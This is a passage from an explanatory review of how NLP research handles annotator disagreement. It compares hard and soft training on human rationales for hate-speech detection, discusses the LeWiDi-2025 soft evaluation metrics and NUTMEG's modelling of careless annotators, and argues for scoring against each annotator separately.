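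For each method, they varied what the model learned from. "Hard" training used the majority's label and words. "Intermediate" training kept the majority's label but used every word that anyone had marked, a random selection of words, or the whole text. "Soft" training used graded weights for the words and, in most cases, for the labels too.

The table shows how well the SRA models matched human rationales. Muscato and colleagues class token-F1 as a hard measure because it needs a definite set of words, and AUPRC as a soft one because it uses the model's whole ranking. The two graded versions differ in the formula that penalises mismatches during training.

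| Rationales used in training | English, token-F1 | English, AUPRC | Portuguese, token-F1 | Portuguese, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random words | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Graded, soft cross-entropy | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
| Graded, KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that hard and soft measures both generally favour softer training. The English results support this for the better of the two formulas, which beat majority training even on token-F1. In Portuguese, majority training did better on both measures. The choice of formula also mattered more than the choice between majority and graded rationales. In English, switching formulas changed token-F1 by 0.21, while the better graded version beat majority training by only 0.03.

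The scoring may have favored majority training in Portuguese. Each comment had two annotators, so a majority presumably means the words that both marked. If the hard measures use the same strict standard, they penalize a model trained on the union, which learned to mark words that either annotator marked.

In English, the SRA model trained on the random words had the highest IoU of all the models (0.557, against 0.539 with majority rationales). If the words came from the whole post and not just from the annotators' marks, a high IoU is weak evidence that a model has learned people's reasons.

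The MRP training method had the most accurate labels on both datasets, but the SRA method matched the annotators' words better. The measures also ranked models differently. Across about ten English configurations, the correlation between IoU and AUPRC was 0.01, so a model's score on one was almost useless for predicting its score on the other. In Portuguese, the correlation was 0.35.

One of their examples shows the same reversal as the sentence about the plot. Three people marked six, eight and five words in a post attacking supporters of immigration. The model with hard training selected as its rationale exactly the six words that a majority marked, and the model with soft training selected exactly the nine that anyone marked. The hard model's token-F1 is therefore 1 against the majority and 0.8 against the union, while the soft model's is 0.8 against the majority and 1 against the union.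 When token-F1 is calculated against each annotator separately and then averaged, the hard model scores 0.87 and the soft model 0.82.

Muscato and colleagues suggest that the longer rationale better captures the diversity of people's reasons, and it does include every word that anyone marked. But the soft model did not capture the spread of the annotators' labels. It gave "offensive" a probability of 70%, although two of the three annotators had chosen "hate speech".

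The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They trained each model with only one random seed, so a gap of 0.03 could be chance. Each text had two or three annotators, which makes the graded weights coarse. With two, a word's weight can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The models are also old. Finally, the researchers used attention as the explanation, and training directly adjusts the same attention they later score, so a good match may show only that the model has learned to reproduce the annotators' marks. Ferreira and colleagues found that such training can leave the rest of the model almost unchanged.

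Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate a model's explanations for 40 posts after soft training, and the raters often disagreed. For a sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the plausibility ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 5. Asking people whether an explanation is convincing avoids merging their marks, but researchers then have to merge the ratings. Nobody rated the explanations from hard training, so the ratings do not show which kind people prefer.

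Some independent evidence suggests that words marked by a minority can be useful. Kamp and colleagues trained four small models on HateXplain with either the words that at least one annotator had marked or only the words that every annotator had marked. The larger set usually helped the models more. It was also more sufficient for predicting the label, though partly just because it contains more of the text. The result supports training on disputed words, but it doesn't show that every disputed word is a good reason for the label.

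### Predicting the group or the person

Researchers have studied disagreement about labels for longer than disagreement about reasons. Plank describes a move towards using soft evaluation alongside ordinary accuracy. Soft evaluation compares a model's probabilities with the spread of people's labels. The Learning with Disagreements competition, which began in 2021, uses this idea. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another.

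Teams could predict the share of annotators who would choose each label, or which label each annotator would choose. An average alone can hide disagreement. For example, four people rated how similar in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average is 1.25, a weakly positive rating that none of them gave.

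The competition also changed how it measured the distance between predicted and actual shares. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, which *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (2024) found could give paradoxical results. One problem is that a perfect prediction does not always get a perfect score. If annotators split evenly between two labels and a model predicts that split, its cross-entropy is 0.69. If they all agree and the model gives their label only 90%, its cross-entropy is 0.11, which counts as better. The 2025 edition instead used measures such as the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares and is 0 whenever the prediction is exactly right.

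The three highest-ranked systems first predicted individual annotators' judgments, then calculated the shares from those predictions. But individual judgments were hard to predict. On irony, the best system was wrong about 28.9% of individual labels, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other system was significantly better than that guess. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether a system could predict the judgments of new annotators.

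None of these tasks involved marked words. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) comes closer by training a model to write explanations as a particular annotator would. It notes that few datasets contain both disagreement and each annotator's own reasons.

### Noise inside the average

The main objection to all the rules that keep disagreement is that they also keep mistakes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) argues that models trained on unfiltered annotations probably give mistakes and deliberately bad answers too much weight. There can be a lot of this noise. *Beyond Consensus* cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators who repeated an item answered inconsistently about 25% of the time.

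With three annotators, graded weights cannot distinguish a mistake from a real disagreement, because a word that only one person marked gets a weight of 1/3 either way.

More annotators would help, because random mistakes spread across many words, while people who share a reading mark the same ones. Suppose 100 people annotate the sentence about the plot. Ten are careless and each mark one word at random, while ten others share an unusual reading and mark "plot". The careless marks add only about 0.01 to each word's weight, while "plot" gets at least 0.10. But some careless annotators make the same mistake. Chiang and Lee found workers who marked only the first word of each text, and if enough workers did this, their marks on "The" would look like a minority reading.

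One reply is to filter out errors before combining the marks. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for labels by asking annotators to reconsider their explanations. NUTMEG is a statistical model that needs no new annotation. It assumes that each group has one correct label for each item, and that each member either gives that label or carelessly picks one out of personal habit. It then estimates each group's labels and how careless each person is.

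Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five annotations per item. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes each item has one correct label for everybody. Unlike the older methods, NUTMEG could usually recover the minority's labels even when they often differed from the majority's.

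It was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, because some items had too few minority annotators. With five annotators drawn at random, about a third of items would have none (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The artificial data also followed the model's assumption that everyone in a group agrees unless they are careless.

That assumption would cause problems with rationales. If Anna marks "dull" and Ben, who belongs to the same group, marks "awful", the model would have to treat at least one of their choices as a mistake. A filter for rationales would need to test whether a word is a good reason, for example by showing it to other readers, rather than whether other members of the group marked it.

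### Minority readings inside the average

Even when annotators make no mistakes, graded weights lose information about which words people marked together. Suppose a film review calls the plot dull and the acting awful. If two of four annotators mark "plot" and "dull" and the other two mark "acting" and "awful", they have chosen different complaints. If two instead mark "plot" and "acting" and the other two mark "dull" and "awful", they disagree about whether to mark the things criticised or the criticisms. In both cases, half the annotators marked each word, so all four words have a weight of 0.5.

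A model that relies on "plot" and "dull" gets the same graded score in both cases, and its average token-F1 is also 0.5 in both. But its scores against the individual annotators are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the first case, because those two words make up one complete reason, and 0.5 for every annotator in the second, because the model relies on half of the words each annotator marked.

Reporting a score for each annotator therefore shows something that both averages hide. Separate scores for each annotator or each group also keep a minority reading from being outvoted. But a group's score is still an average, and *Beyond Consensus* warns that modelling groups can hide the differences within them and make their boundaries seem more real than they are.

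Individual scores are also noisier and harder to turn into a ranking. A developer choosing between the two models described at the start of this section would still have to decide whether to please two annotators or the third. Publishing every annotator's marks at least lets other people apply a different rule.
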